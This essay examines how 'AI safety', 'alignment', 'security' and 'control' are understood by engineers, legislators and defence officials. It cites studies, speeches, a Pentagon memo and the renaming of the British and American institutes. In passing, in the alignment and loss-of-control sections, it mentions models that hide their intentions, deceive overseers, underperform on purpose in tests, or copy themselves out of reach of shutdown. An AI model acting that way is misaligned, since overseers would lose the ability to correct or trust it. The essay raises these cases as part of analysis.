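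Khlaaf and Myers West believe the confusion has also damaged the word "safety". They quote J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, as saying that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future, but that building things such as "reliable power plants" will. They reply that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering, and they blame talk of alignment and speculative capabilities for separating the word from this engineering. That is possible, but they offer no evidence that Vance would have been friendlier to safety engineers, who also tell companies what they may not build.

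*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), a study of 75 public texts from three companies that make chatbots, supports part of the charge. The researchers found that the companies presented safety as a continuing process of monitoring, red-teaming and gradual release, and spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments while leaving it unclear who is accountable. MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, requires a particular authority to accept the remaining risk. The study interprets public statements, so it gives little evidence of how the companies' own engineers use the word.

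The accusation about motive is harder to support. Khlaaf and Myers West allow that some of the weakening may be inadvertent, but they also write that "AI safety" proponents are working to speed up the adoption of AI in defence. Some companies do sell to the armed forces while talking about safety, but the accusation does not fit the many other people who use the term and want AI development to slow down.

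Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but Khlaaf's 2023 paper contains the material for one. Engineers can list the ways a pump may fail because somebody designed each part for a purpose. Nobody designs a trained model's behaviour in this way. Khlaaf writes that the model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. She adds that engineers cannot yet quantify its new kinds of failure, and that many of their usual tools, including mathematical proof and comprehensive testing, do not carry over. Some hazard analysis methods help because they are designed to find dangerous interactions between parts rather than broken parts, but someone still has to think of the interaction. A red team that spends weeks provoking a model may find hazards that nobody could have listed beforehand. The Department of Defense acknowledges a version of this problem on its system safety page,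 where it calls for further development of the discipline to cope with AI and autonomous systems.

Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that new methods do not need to take the names of old ones. Engineers keep a bridge closed until they can show that it will carry traffic, and they do not call a few days of driving lorries over it a safety case. Khlaaf proposes that developers narrow the claim by defining an "operational design domain", the conditions under which a system is supposed to work, and assessing the risks within it. A self-driving system may be fit for motorways in clear weather but not for city streets. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular design of aircraft rather than "vehicles" in general.

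This works well for a hospital that is buying a tool to sort X-rays. It is harder to apply when a company releases a general-purpose model to millions of people, who will use it in ways the company has not imagined. It also does not fully deal with a system that might get around the limits people set for it, which is what many AI safety researchers fear most. Khlaaf and Myers West set this danger aside as speculative and impossible to verify. Their dispute with those researchers is partly about what AI systems can do, so agreeing on terms would not settle it.

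### Three kinds of alignment work

Machine-learning engineers are more likely than safety engineers to know the word "alignment", but they do not all mean the same thing by it. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) ask anyone who uses the term what they are aligning, and with what. They describe three common answers, each leading to different work.

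| Name | What should be aligned | With what | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Behaviour that developers can measure | The developers' intentions | Training models to follow instructions and invent fewer facts |
| Social Judiciousness | A system in actual use | A social or moral standard | Studying bias, misinformation and the effects of recommendation systems |
| Takeover Avoidance | The aims of future, very capable AI | Aims that do not lead to a takeover | Looking for hidden goals and deception |

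The first meaning of "alignment" is close to ordinary product engineering. OpenAI's researchers used it when they described language models that gave untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users". In this sense, an engineer who makes an image model describe pictures more accurately is doing alignment work. She may be puzzled to hear a campaigner call alignment an unsolved problem on which human survival depends.

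A system can succeed in one sense and fail in another, as with the one that scheduled a hospital's operating theatres. A video site's recommendation system may achieve Task Reliability by getting all the clicks its designers hoped for, but fail on Social Judiciousness because it makes people addicted or hostile to one another. If developers train a model to keep its written reasoning free of anything offensive or alarming, users may be happier, but the model could learn to conceal its intentions, which would make a takeover harder to prevent.

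Jha and her co-authors find a conflict even in work that sounds harmless. Engineers try to reduce "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact, and people worried about misinformation have good reason to support this work. People worried about an AI takeover may object, because a model with a more accurate picture of the world may also understand its own situation better. It could use this understanding to deceive its overseers or do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities.

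No one knows how serious these conflicts are. The paper is a conceptual argument, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use surveys or interviews. They leave it to future research to find out how often reducing hallucinations makes models better at deception. They also accept that some projects, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data, serve more than one kind of alignment.

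The paper goes too far when it argues that no single ideal can include two kinds of alignment if a measure helps one and harms the other. A drug can be good for the heart and bad for the liver, and doctors conclude from this that health has several parts and that treatments involve trade-offs, not that "health" has no unified meaning. The paper does show that a person who funds "alignment" without asking which kind may pay for work that does nothing about their main concern.

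Lawmakers face the same difficulty. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent", and Jha and her co-authors point out that the law's discussion of audits does not distinguish between the meanings of "alignment". An auditor could test a model for demographic bias when the worry was that it might copy itself to other computers, or the other way round.

The three meanings also clarify Khlaaf's argument. Task Reliability is a system requirement in her sense, and she is right that achieving it does not make a system safe. Takeover Avoidance looks more like an entry on a safety engineer's list of hazards, because it starts with a harm to be prevented. Social Judiciousness is close to her own concern with harm to people outside the transaction. A speaker who wants safety engineers to take alignment seriously would probably do better to describe the hazard than to use the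 word "alignment".

### Harm from the technology or from its use

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and teacher, would drop "safety" instead. He explained why in *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (Ng, 2025), a letter to readers written during the Paris summit on AI in February 2025. He argues that a laptop is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, because any harm depends on how people use it. Since AI is also a general-purpose technology, he thinks people should try to prevent harmful applications, such as fake pornographic images of real people, rather than try to make the technology safe. He prefers "responsible AI" because the phrase places responsibility on the people who build and use the applications.

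Ng accepts that some machines are unsafe because of how they are built. A badly designed aeroplane is likely to crash even with a skilled and attentive pilot, so engineers rightly speak of aircraft safety. His case therefore depends on whether AI is more like the laptop or the aeroplane. His own list of harmful applications includes potentially unsafe medical diagnoses, which weakens his case. If a model invents a symptom while a careful doctor is using it as intended, the fault lies at least partly in the model. Engineers may also doubt the laptop comparison, since manufacturers have recalled laptop batteries that caught fire.

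Khlaaf agrees with Ng that nobody can judge a general-purpose model without knowing its use. She therefore wants a risk assessment for each use, while he wants people to stop calling the subject safety. His term also leaves less room for the fear of losing control of AI, because it implies that a responsible person decides what the system does. Ng would not mind this, since he dismisses such fears as science fiction. He says that the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England slowed European AI development without making anyone safer. He hopes that the new term will bring the benefits of AI sooner, so others may think that engineers who adopt it only because it sounds more precise are arguing for faster development.

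## What do politicians and their staff hear?

Andrew Ng published his letter against the phrase "AI safety" during the Paris summit of February 2025, where Vice-President J.D. Vance declined to talk about the subject. Ng thought the phrase misdescribed a technology, whereas Vance connected it with excessive caution and regulation. Politicians leave a fuller record than engineers do, because they make speeches, issue press releases and name government bodies. But this record shows what they want the public to hear, so a politician's praise or criticism of "AI safety" may not reveal whether they understand what researchers mean by it.

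### A word for almost every harm

*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, a column on the news site Semafor (Albergotti, 2024), reported that by March 2024 people were using "AI safety" for nearly every possible harm from automated software, including an image generator's choice of which ethnicities to draw. The mandate of the new American AI Safety Institute ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

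That week the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, held a panel on what the term should cover. An attendee told Albergotti of a worry that "AI safety" might become another name for what conservatives call "woke AI", because the wide definition covered political subjects such as content moderation as well as non-political ones such as preventing bioweapons. Google's Gemini model had recently drawn America's founding fathers as Black. Mike Solana of the venture capital firm Founders Fund, who often criticises content moderation, called it absurd to use the same term for that and for threats to civilisation.

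Albergotti shared the worry, writing that the American agency for workplace safety protects workers from physical harm and nobody asks it to also retrain the unemployed or cut carbon emissions. Yudkowsky told him that keeping AIs from killing everyone and getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans were different projects that needed different names. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation long concerned with existential risk, advised people worried about deepfakes to talk about deepfakes.

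Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, disagreed. She told Albergotti that university researchers, and later technology companies' trust and safety teams, had defined the subject broadly from the start, and that the British government's institute had tried to narrow it. She cited a speech by Kamala Harris, then vice-president, that discussed teenagers' mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers. Nelson said all of these issues had some support in both parties.

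Nelson was answering the 2024 warning, almost a year before Vance spoke. Her account of the term's history and the warning's prediction could both be right, since a term can be broad from the beginning and still become partisan. Her examples do not include racial bias, however, which was the subject conservatives were complaining about.

### Which problems divide legislators

American state legislatures passed laws on AI before most people had heard of ChatGPT, and their votes show which subjects split the parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey of state legislators with four case studies of AI regulation enacted between 2019 and 2022. The survey went by email to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans were somewhat over-represented among the respondents.

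Democrats and Republicans largely agreed that AI was a problem. When asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than something easy to address. About two thirds wanted to start regulating immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation, compared with only 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred less formal oversight or self-regulation by industry.

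The case studies show how a bill could gain or lose Republican votes. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial. The bill's supporters first argued that the software could introduce racial bias. One opponent denied that the bias existed, and a representative of defence lawyers called it "a theoretical potential problem". The bill's Republican sponsor then said his main concern was that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed the requirement to show that the software was free from bias, kept the requirement to open it to public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously.

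The other cases were similar. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties voted to make employers tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 debate about AI in insurance centred on discrimination and ended in a party-line vote. The next year, Colorado legislators from both parties voted to restrict facial recognition, after a debate in which racial bias was only one of several concerns.

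Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", which means placing a new issue in whichever policy field has the friendliest politics. Idaho's sponsor did this when he moved the issue from racial fairness to open government. But the bills changed along with the arguments, so we cannot tell from the votes how much any word mattered. An Idaho legislator may have voted for the final bill because he liked the talk of transparency, or because nobody would have to prove the absence of bias. In Colorado the witnesses also differed. Six academics testified for the facial recognition bill, but none appeared in the insurance debate.

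*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which compares survey answers from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican officials were less supportive than Democrats of regulating AI, including through policies on safety, fairness and unemployment. The parties differed less over what AI would do.

None of this research tested the phrase "AI safety", but it makes the warning of 2024 more plausible. A broad term can attract both parties while nobody says what it covers. When people start using it for a subject that already divides the parties, such as racial bias, those who oppose action on that subject have a reason to resist everything else the term covers. Aguirre's advice to be specific would therefore help a campaigner against bioweapons, who does not want to share the blame for an image generator, but it might hurt a campaigner against discrimination. Jacobson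 and colleagues found that specific talk of racial bias lost Republican support, while general talk of "social and ethical risks" did not. They suggest that vagueness may help get a first law passed but may also make it harder to implement.

### What Vance objected to

"I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," Vance said in Paris on 11 February 2025, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said AI safety had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier, and that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". The administration, he said, would keep American AI the world's standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free from ideological bias and censorship, and make it a source of jobs.

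He contrasted "safety" with "opportunity" before he mentioned bias. His first complaint was that people at such conferences are "too risk averse" and that restricting AI would benefit established companies and paralyse a promising technology. He made the same complaint in the line about "hand-wringing about safety" that Khlaaf and Myers West quoted. He turned to speech only later, saying that of course he wanted the internet to be "a safe place", but that protecting a child from a predator was quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considers misinformation.

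Vance therefore had two objections, one to rules that slow an industry and one to rules that limit speech. David Krueger's claim that the Trump administration conflated "AI safety" with "wokeness" fits the second better than the first. Vance's supporters also responded to different parts of the speech. The R Street Institute, a think tank, praised him in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* for rejecting European regulation as both risk-averse and "speech-limiting". Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the move away from treating AI as "inherently a safety issue" and tied it to economic growth. A campaigner who assures a Republican staffer that AI safety has nothing to do with diversity answers the objection about speech, but a staffer who shares the Chamber's concern will still want to know what safety rules would cost.

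Axios (2025) reported that the American institute's staff had not been invited to Paris and that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass dismissal of probationary employees. The dismissals are weak evidence of hostility to the word "safety", because they affected the whole federal government and most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was new.

Defenders of the AI Safety Institute avoided the word "safety" and appealed to security and competition instead. In Fortune (2025), Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said that cuts would deprive the country of its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks and do immense harm to national security. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". Both men may have been choosing terms for a Republican government, although security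 and competition were also real parts of the institute's work.

### Two governments rename their institutes

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced three days after Vance's speech that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The American government dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in June, and the two governments gave different reasons for the changes.

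| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 February 2025 | 3 June 2025 |
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Main reason given | To match the public's expectations and the institute's focus on serious risks | To stop "censorship and regulations" from limiting innovators |
| Outside the remit | Bias and freedom of speech | No stated exclusions, but privacy and workforce skills are missing from the list of tasks |
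| In the remit | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, threats to human control | Voluntary testing with companies; cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| New emphasis | Crime, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse | Foreign AI systems, international competition and resistance to foreign regulation |

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the new name matched "what most people would expect" such an institute to do. He added that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and did not decide what counts as bias or look into freedom of speech. He cited no survey or other evidence of what people expect.

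It is hard to identify anything the British institute gave up. In the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Both men had an interest in claiming continuity, but Nelson's complaint supports them. A year earlier, she had criticised the institute for confining "safety" to technical issues with future advanced AI. When Kyle ruled out bias, he was mostly announcing a limit that outsiders had already noticed. Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons science committee, that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias.

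The timing suggests that Kyle may have had Washington in mind, and his emphasis on bias and free speech fits, since those were American complaints. But he didn't mention Vance, and as a Labour minister he had his own reasons to prefer "security". His government had just published a plan for economic growth through AI, and he told his audience that businesses would only use AI if they could trust it.

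Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, was much more hostile to the old approach. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained, without giving an example, that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security", and he promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence he said that AI systems would remain secure "to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), a technology policy researcher at Harvard, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

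Lutnick's complaint complicates the advice to use "security" as the safe alternative for Republicans. Advocates had defended the institute on national security grounds in February, but by June Lutnick, a cabinet member, was describing national security as a cover for censorship. He also did not adopt the British name, which the Center for AI Policy had thought Washington might copy.

The American institute nevertheless kept much of its technical work. CAISI would remain within NIST, make voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their systems for national security risks. MacKenzie therefore described the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", with support from both parties. MacKenzie was writing for Carson's organisation, which had campaigned to save the institute and had good reason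 to welcome the outcome. The description omits CAISI's new duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries.

### Does "security" leave out accidents?

There is a reasonable case for "security". Kyle told the Munich conference that criminals had used a live deepfake on a video call to steal $25 million, that AI models had reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that testers had got round the safeguards of every model the institute examined. All of these problems involve someone who is trying to do harm or could help others do it. They are matters for the police, the intelligence services and the defence ministry, the bodies Kyle wanted the institute to work with. The institute's scientists may also do better work if nobody expects them to settle arguments about free speech.

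On the day of Kyle's speech, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) made the case against. "Safety" covers harm in general, while "security" suggests an opponent, so people speak of aviation safety when a machine may be faulty and airport security when someone may attack. The group compared a government that studies only misuse to an aviation authority that checks the pilot and ignores the aeroplane. An AI system that runs a water supply or an electricity grid could fail disastrously without an attacker. The group accepted either name and thought debating them a waste of time, provided that the institutes studied technical failures as well as misuse.

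This criticism fits the British press release better than it fits Kyle's speech. The release names weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which have a human culprit. In the speech, Kyle also said the scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". A journalist or official who read only the release could easily conclude that the institute had dropped the danger many AI safety researchers fear most. The American list is more open to the criticism, because it tells CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. An official could read "demonstrable" as excluding a loss of control that has not happened yet.

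Specialists in computer security may misunderstand the new name in another way. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* reports that specialists who were asked about the changes in both countries agreed that AI security means protecting models from hacking, data theft and tampering, which is close to Khlaaf's definition. Kyle, however, was mainly talking about protecting the country from people who use AI. Chris Sestito, who runs an AI security company, described keeping nuclear secrets out of a model as *safety*, though a defence minister would surely call it security. He also feared that people would come to see AI safety as censorship, as had already happened in arguments about social media.

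*For Policy's Sake*, a LessWrong post by a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company, is rare first-hand evidence of how policy people understand these terms in private. The lawyer sits on a European Commission expert panel and found that regulators often group safety and security together. The lawyer also told a reader that the vast majority of the policymakers they had spoken to thought alignment was "some sort of security ideal". When asked how many people this was and how senior they were, the lawyer said they were mainly based in the EU and Britain and mentioned panel members and think tanks, but gave no number.

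The confusion could have practical effects. In the lawyer's example, engineers test a system by deliberately trying to trick it. A regulator may classify this test as security because it resembles an attack, even if its purpose is to find out whether a self-driving car will fail to notice a pedestrian. Under its first article, the EU's AI Act aims for a high level of protection of "health, safety, fundamental rights". An official in Brussels may therefore first encounter "safety" as a legal objective alongside fundamental rights, while American politicians are fighting over whether the word should include such things.

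### "Loss of control" in a minister's speech

Kyle began his Munich speech to defence and foreign policy officials by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists". Towards the end, he still said that "losing oversight and control of advanced AI systems", and of AGI in particular, would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". Few campaigners put it more strongly, yet Kyle went on to promise that testing would not hold back innovation.

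He used the phrase in nearly the same sense as AI researchers do. He had just described AI agents that act "of their own accord", and he cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The phrase also needs less explanation than "alignment". A listener who has never heard of AGI can understand that people might lose their authority over a machine, even if the listener imagines this happening in a different way.

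Ten days later, Kyle repeated much of this passage in his letter to Onwurah, including the warning about risks from the models themselves, but left out the sentence about losing control. The press release includes neither the warning nor that sentence. He may have thought the phrase suited a conference better than an official letter, or someone may have shortened the text. This one speech shows that a British minister found the phrase acceptable in public, but it doesn't show that the phrase persuades officials generally.

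Lutnick's statement mentions AI systems with "covert, malicious behavior", but only as a danger of using adversaries' AI. It does not mention loss of control. Researchers who study loss of control also worry about hidden behaviour, but they would look for it in American models too. An official responsible for the American remit who is briefed about hidden goals might therefore assume that a foreign government put them there.

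### The American vocabulary since 2025

Between February and March 2025, the White House invited the public to comment on its planned AI Action Plan. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) analysed all 10,068 responses in *The People Have Spoken*. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to assign each comment up to two of six outlooks, such as "Accelerationist", "Safety Advocate" and "National Security Hawk". In a trial comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo gave the same outlook about 85% of the time. The researchers also closely read 45 responses from prominent organisations. They discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else.

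Carvão and colleagues found that companies and civil society groups used "safety" in different senses in their submissions to the White House. Companies treated it as a technical property that standards and testing can secure. Civil society groups connected it with fairness, public oversight and ways for people to seek redress. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, for instance, wanted systems that were "safe, effective, and fair", with legally enforceable audits for bias. True Ventures, an investment firm, proposed a "SAFETY Act for AI" that would limit companies' legal liability.

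The companies, with the notable exception of Anthropic, did little to advocate for safety. But Anthropic made much of its case in terms of national security. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and to require tests if there was evidence that AI systems posed "critical national security risks". It evidently thought either that the new administration would respond better to security than to safety, or that security was the stronger argument.

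The study has limits as evidence of how people use these terms. The researchers instructed the language model not to rely on key phrases alone, but they also listed "AI safety" among the phrases typical of a Safety Advocate. The label therefore depends partly on word choice, which makes it less useful for explaining word choice. The finding about the two senses of "safety" comes mainly from the 45 submissions that the researchers read themselves. People who respond to a government consultation are not a representative sample of the public. Their comments show what officials received but don't show how officials interpreted it.

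The government continued to remove the word "safety" from the names of its own institutions. At the end of May 2026, according to The National (2026), NIST's AI Safety Consortium became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The Biden administration had ordered the consortium's creation to support "safe and trustworthy AI". NIST said the new name reflected wider goals, including innovation and the adoption of AI, and would help to carry out President Trump's action plan. As before, testing would continue under the new name, with six task groups still working on measuring and evaluating AI systems.

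Politicians can discuss the harms that "AI safety" covers without using the term. Political Wire's *One Issue Uniting Democrats and Republicans* (May 2026) quoted the *New York Times* on growing unease about AI in both parties, over jobs, energy prices, education, privacy and mental health. Several of these concerns would count as AI safety under Nelson's definition. A Republican can campaign on any of them without using a term that his own vice-president has mocked. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) likewise starts from the observation that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. This suggests that "AI safety" began to signal which camp a speaker belonged to in Washington before AI itself became a partisan issue for voters.

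Conflict over AI may still grow. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, describes AI's effect on work as a new area of party conflict. Its examples include a 2025 report in which Senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. In Paris, Vance had said that AI would never replace human beings and would make workers more productive. Both men are talking about employment, but they disagree about how AI will affect it, and better wording would not resolve that disagreement.

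Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found the same kind of disagreement among guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series popular in the technology industry. They used several language models to break the guests' arguments into facts, forecasts, definitions, beliefs about causes and value judgements. On existential risk and on jobs, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over forecasts and causes. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Definitions played a larger part in arguments about AI companions, where people dispute what counts as a real relationship. Most podcast guests know the field's vocabulary far better than legislators do, so misunderstood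 terms could matter more in a committee room than in these interviews.

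## What do military and defence officials hear?

Officers often encounter the word "safety". A rifle has a safety catch, the US Navy has a Naval Safety Command, and the US Air Force has a Safety Center. The Pentagon wrote its own system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, and DARPA put "safe" in the titles of several programmes. Britain's Ministry of Defence called its 2022 policy on military AI *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. These examples make it doubtful that military leaders in general strongly dislike the word, as they do in the LessWrong story about Washington.

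Armed forces have also lost their own soldiers because of unreliable machines. In 1991 a software timing error kept a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud missile, which killed 28 Americans in Dhahran. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites such incidents as the reason for decades of investment in testing.

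Handling a weapon safely is different from restricting its use. A rifle is safe to handle if it fires when the soldier pulls the trigger and at no other time. Soldiers also follow many rules about whom they may shoot at, from the laws of war to the rules of engagement for a particular operation. These rules come from their own commanders and governments. A limit that comes from a company or a campaign group has a different standing, even if it forbids the same act.

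In a post on 27 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, attacked the AI company Anthropic for refusing to lift limits on military use of its model, limits that the company defended partly on safety grounds. (The Trump administration has called the Department of Defense the Department of War since September 2025.) He wrote that Anthropic's terms of service would never outweigh "the safety, the readiness, or the lives of American troops". Hegseth used "safety" to mean protecting his own side, but rejected a supplier's right to set limits.

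Hegseth's post fits the LessWrong comparison with gun safety, but it doesn't confirm the Washington story, because he is a politician and was writing for the public. Surveys of officers would be better evidence. Paul Lushenko, a scholar at Cornell University, has surveyed American officers about their trust in AI-enabled weapons, but that doesn't show how they react to the phrase "AI safety". An officer may distrust a drone that picks its own targets and still be irritated by the phrase.

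### Control of what?

One commenter in the LessWrong exchange suggested saying "control" to military listeners instead. Officers know the word from "command and control", which concerns authority over people. A commander tells his troops what he wants to achieve, which officers call the commander's intent, and expects them to use their initiative when the plan breaks down. An officer who hears "loss of control" may think of a unit that has lost contact or ignored an order. Remedies such as restoring communications or replacing the officer in charge work only because most of the unit wants to be back under command.

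A defence official may also think of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Campaigners have demanded "meaningful human control" over such weapons since about 2013, when the British group Article 36 popularised the phrase. The American government prefers the term "human judgment". Its Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

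A warship's missile defence shows why the choice between "appropriate" judgment and "meaningful" control matters. A missile may leave only seconds to react, so the captain switches the guns to automatic and they fire without further approval. She has used her judgment about when and where to switch them on, which could count as appropriate under the directive's wording. Whether she has meaningful control over each shot is harder to say. Some people would be satisfied that she understands the system and can turn it off, while others would want a person to approve the target. Critics of "appropriate" can fairly object that it sets no minimum. Its defenders can reply that any fixed minimum might rule out weapons that protect a crew, and that "meaningful" is no more exact.

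In US defence, "control" has recently also come to mean a supplier's power over how the armed forces use its product. So when a speaker recommends "keeping control of AI", officials could understand the phrase in at least four ways.

| Subject | Object of control | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Command and control | Forces assigned to a commander | A unit acts against its orders |
| Human control of weapons | The choice and attack of targets | A drone attacks something that no person chose |
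| A supplier's control | What a customer may do with a product | A company forbids a use in the middle of an operation |
| Loss of control, as AI researchers mean it | The AI system itself | A system copies itself to outside computers, and its operators can no longer shut it down |

A defence official will probably think first of autonomous weapons, because governments have argued about them for over a decade. Autonomous weapons and loss of control overlap, but either can occur without the other. A drone can do exactly what its designers intended and still kill people whom nobody chose as targets. An AI system that writes software can escape its operators' control without being connected to a weapon.

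A misunderstanding can go unnoticed here because the official has a sensible answer to the question he thinks he heard. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". An official could repeat this in good faith to someone warning him about systems that resist being shut down. Peter Kyle avoided the problem in his speech to the Munich conference by naming what people might lose control of, "advanced AI systems".

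### Terms that engineers and diplomats do not share

On 7 May 2026 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs held a webinar about the words that technical and policy people use for military AI. The speakers were Lushenko, Zena Assaad of the Australian National University and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, and more than 160 diplomats, engineers, academics and campaigners took part. Richard (2026), who moderated the discussion, summarises it in *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* but does not say who made most of the remarks.

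The panel listed terms that mean different things to different communities, including trust, reliability, accuracy, predictability, autonomy, "human-machine teaming", "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment". Some panellists attributed the differences to what each profession needs. Engineers narrow a term to a single meaning so that they can measure it, while lawyers, diplomats and the writers of military doctrine may deliberately leave room for interpretation. If so, a shared glossary would solve only part of the problem, because a diplomat who accepted an engineer's definition might lose the vagueness that allowed other governments to sign an agreement.

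Panellists also said that parts of the AI community had added to the confusion in policy discussions by giving new meanings to "safety" and "red teaming". Khlaaf has made the same complaint in print, so the panellists' remarks may not be independent support for her view.

Military officials may mistake an AI system's accuracy for predictability. In AI research, accuracy is the share of correct answers on a particular set of test cases. A system that correctly identifies 95 of 100 vehicles in photographs taken over a desert in daylight has an accuracy of 95%, but that result is little guide to how well it will do in a snowy town at dusk. A weapon is predictable only if its users can anticipate how it will behave in all the conditions in which they expect to use it. An official who assumes the 95% also applies on the battlefield may trust the system too much and allow people less time to check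 its targets.

Distrust can also cause problems. One panellist said that junior leaders in a hierarchy may watch what their peers and superiors do with a system instead of judging it themselves, which the panellist called "trust by proxy". If officers pick up attitudes to words in the same way, a minister's public scorn for a term could have more influence in an army than in a university, but this is speculation and the panellists did not discuss it.

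The panel disagreed about the role of "control" in civilian casualties. Some speakers attributed civilian casualty rates in current operations to these misunderstandings. Another blamed the people who had outsourced human control, not the systems themselves, and argued that certain armed forces had used large armed drones to reduce civilian casualties to an unprecedented degree.

Panellists also pointed out that military safety standards already set thresholds for new systems. They suggested that if an AI system cannot meet them, the armed forces should judge it unsuitable rather than lower the thresholds. Some wanted governments to buy AI more slowly, and blamed a "fabricated urgency" for cutting short the usual tests. The American government had adopted nearly the opposite policy four months earlier.

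### What is "imperfect alignment"?

The Department of War (2026) set out that policy in a six-page memo of 9 January from Hegseth to senior officials and commanders. He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and launched seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The word "safety" does not appear in the memo.

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", which can mean at least three things in that sentence.

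CNAS takes the term to mean AI alignment, meaning that systems pursue the objectives people intend. On that reading, the sentence is an instruction to commanders to use models that may sometimes pursue the wrong objective, on the grounds that waiting for better ones would be more dangerous.

The Pentagon's own AI office defines alignment differently, as "a measure of whether artificial intelligence models represent human preferences or values" (quoted in a CNAS note). If Hegseth meant it that way, he was prepared to tolerate models whose values differ somewhat from their users' values. That would be inconsistent with the next page, where he banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and gave officials 90 days to develop tests of objectivity as a main criterion for buying models.

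The third possibility is agreement within the organisation. Managers often talk of getting everyone "aligned" before they act, and Hegseth may have meant that his staff should go ahead without waiting for every office to agree. The rest of the memo gives this reading some support. It uses the word twice more, both times about organisations, when Hegseth describes the strategy as "aligned with" the president's AI Action Plan and when he orders officials to make sure existing guidance "aligns with" his directives. The sentence itself doesn't refer to how models behave, and it comes from a paragraph about how quickly the department adopts new technology. But people who draft an AI strategy probably know the technical term, and "risks" is a strong word for disagreement between offices.

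The text does not make clear which reading is correct, and the readings lead to different actions. A programme manager who accepts the third reading will skip a meeting, but one who accepts the first may put into service a system that has behaved strangely in tests.

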